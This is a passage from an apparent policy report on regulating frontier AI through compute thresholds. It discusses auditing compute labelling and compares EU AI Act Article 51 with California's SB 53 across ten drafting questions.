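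That definition would be too blunt for a restriction lasting years, which would need finer categories and someone to check them. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log every job on their chips and publish a breakdown, for example every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute labelled this way went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% in a single report but 97% over six reports, or about three months. The auditor would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and a company trying to hide one would write the description carefully. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method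 too weak to use against such a company, but estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

### Ten questions for two existing laws

The questions used to draft the model clause can also expose gaps in other provisions. The table applies them to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, together with the procedure in Article 52, and to the definitions in California's SB 53.

| Question | Article 51, EU AI Act | California's frontier-model definition |
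|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule name the danger behind the measure? | Yes, systemic risk from "high impact capabilities" | The law names catastrophic risk, but the definition mentions only compute |
| 2. Can a dangerous model pass below the first filter? | Yes, but the Commission can designate it | Yes, and no one can designate it |
| 3. How closely does the measure follow the danger? | Loosely for compute; the law also allows benchmarks | Loosely |
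| 4. How much error does the rule allow? | Compute estimates must be accurate to within 30% | The definition gives no margin |
| 5. Who measures, and who declares a crossing? | The developer reports; the Commission decides | The developer counts; crossing the number is enough |
| 6. What can a developer leave out? | Compute used to train a larger model for distillation | Unclear for distillation and synthetic data |
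| 7. Does the consequence suit the evidence? | Mostly: risk assessment and mitigation, with a chance to rebut | Mostly: reports, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| 8. Is there a backstop date? | No | No |
| 9. Who can change the number, and the measure? | The Commission can change the number and add indicators | Only the legislature can change either |
| 10. What happens if the evidence is missing or unclear? | Above 10^25, the model stays covered | The definition doesn't say |

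Article 51 does better on the second, ninth and tenth questions. Under the Act, the European Commission must reject a developer's rebuttal if the developer has not supported it well enough, so unclear evidence leaves the model covered. But a model below 10^25 remains outside the rules until the Commission finds enough evidence to designate it.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer contesting the presumption must base its rebuttal on its model's capabilities. If it can choose which test results to submit, it could run a test five times and submit only the lowest score. The Commission could reduce this risk by giving little weight to runs that the developer had not registered in advance.

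The Act also lacks a pass mark for capability. Its text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers models found to have high-impact capabilities when evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but the only number it gives is for compute. The criteria for designating a model, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begin with inputs to training (the number of parameters, the data and the compute) and only later include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could probably set a pass mark using its power to add benchmarks.

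The regulator would then need people to run the tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. One forecast puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. If all of them reached the European market, a unit of that size would have about three to nine models per person.

California's definition is easier to apply because a developer needs only its own compute records to know whether it is covered. Adding a screening test as a second way to qualify would cover efficient models that even AB 1's lower threshold would miss, but legislators would have to decide who runs the test and how many attempts a developer gets.
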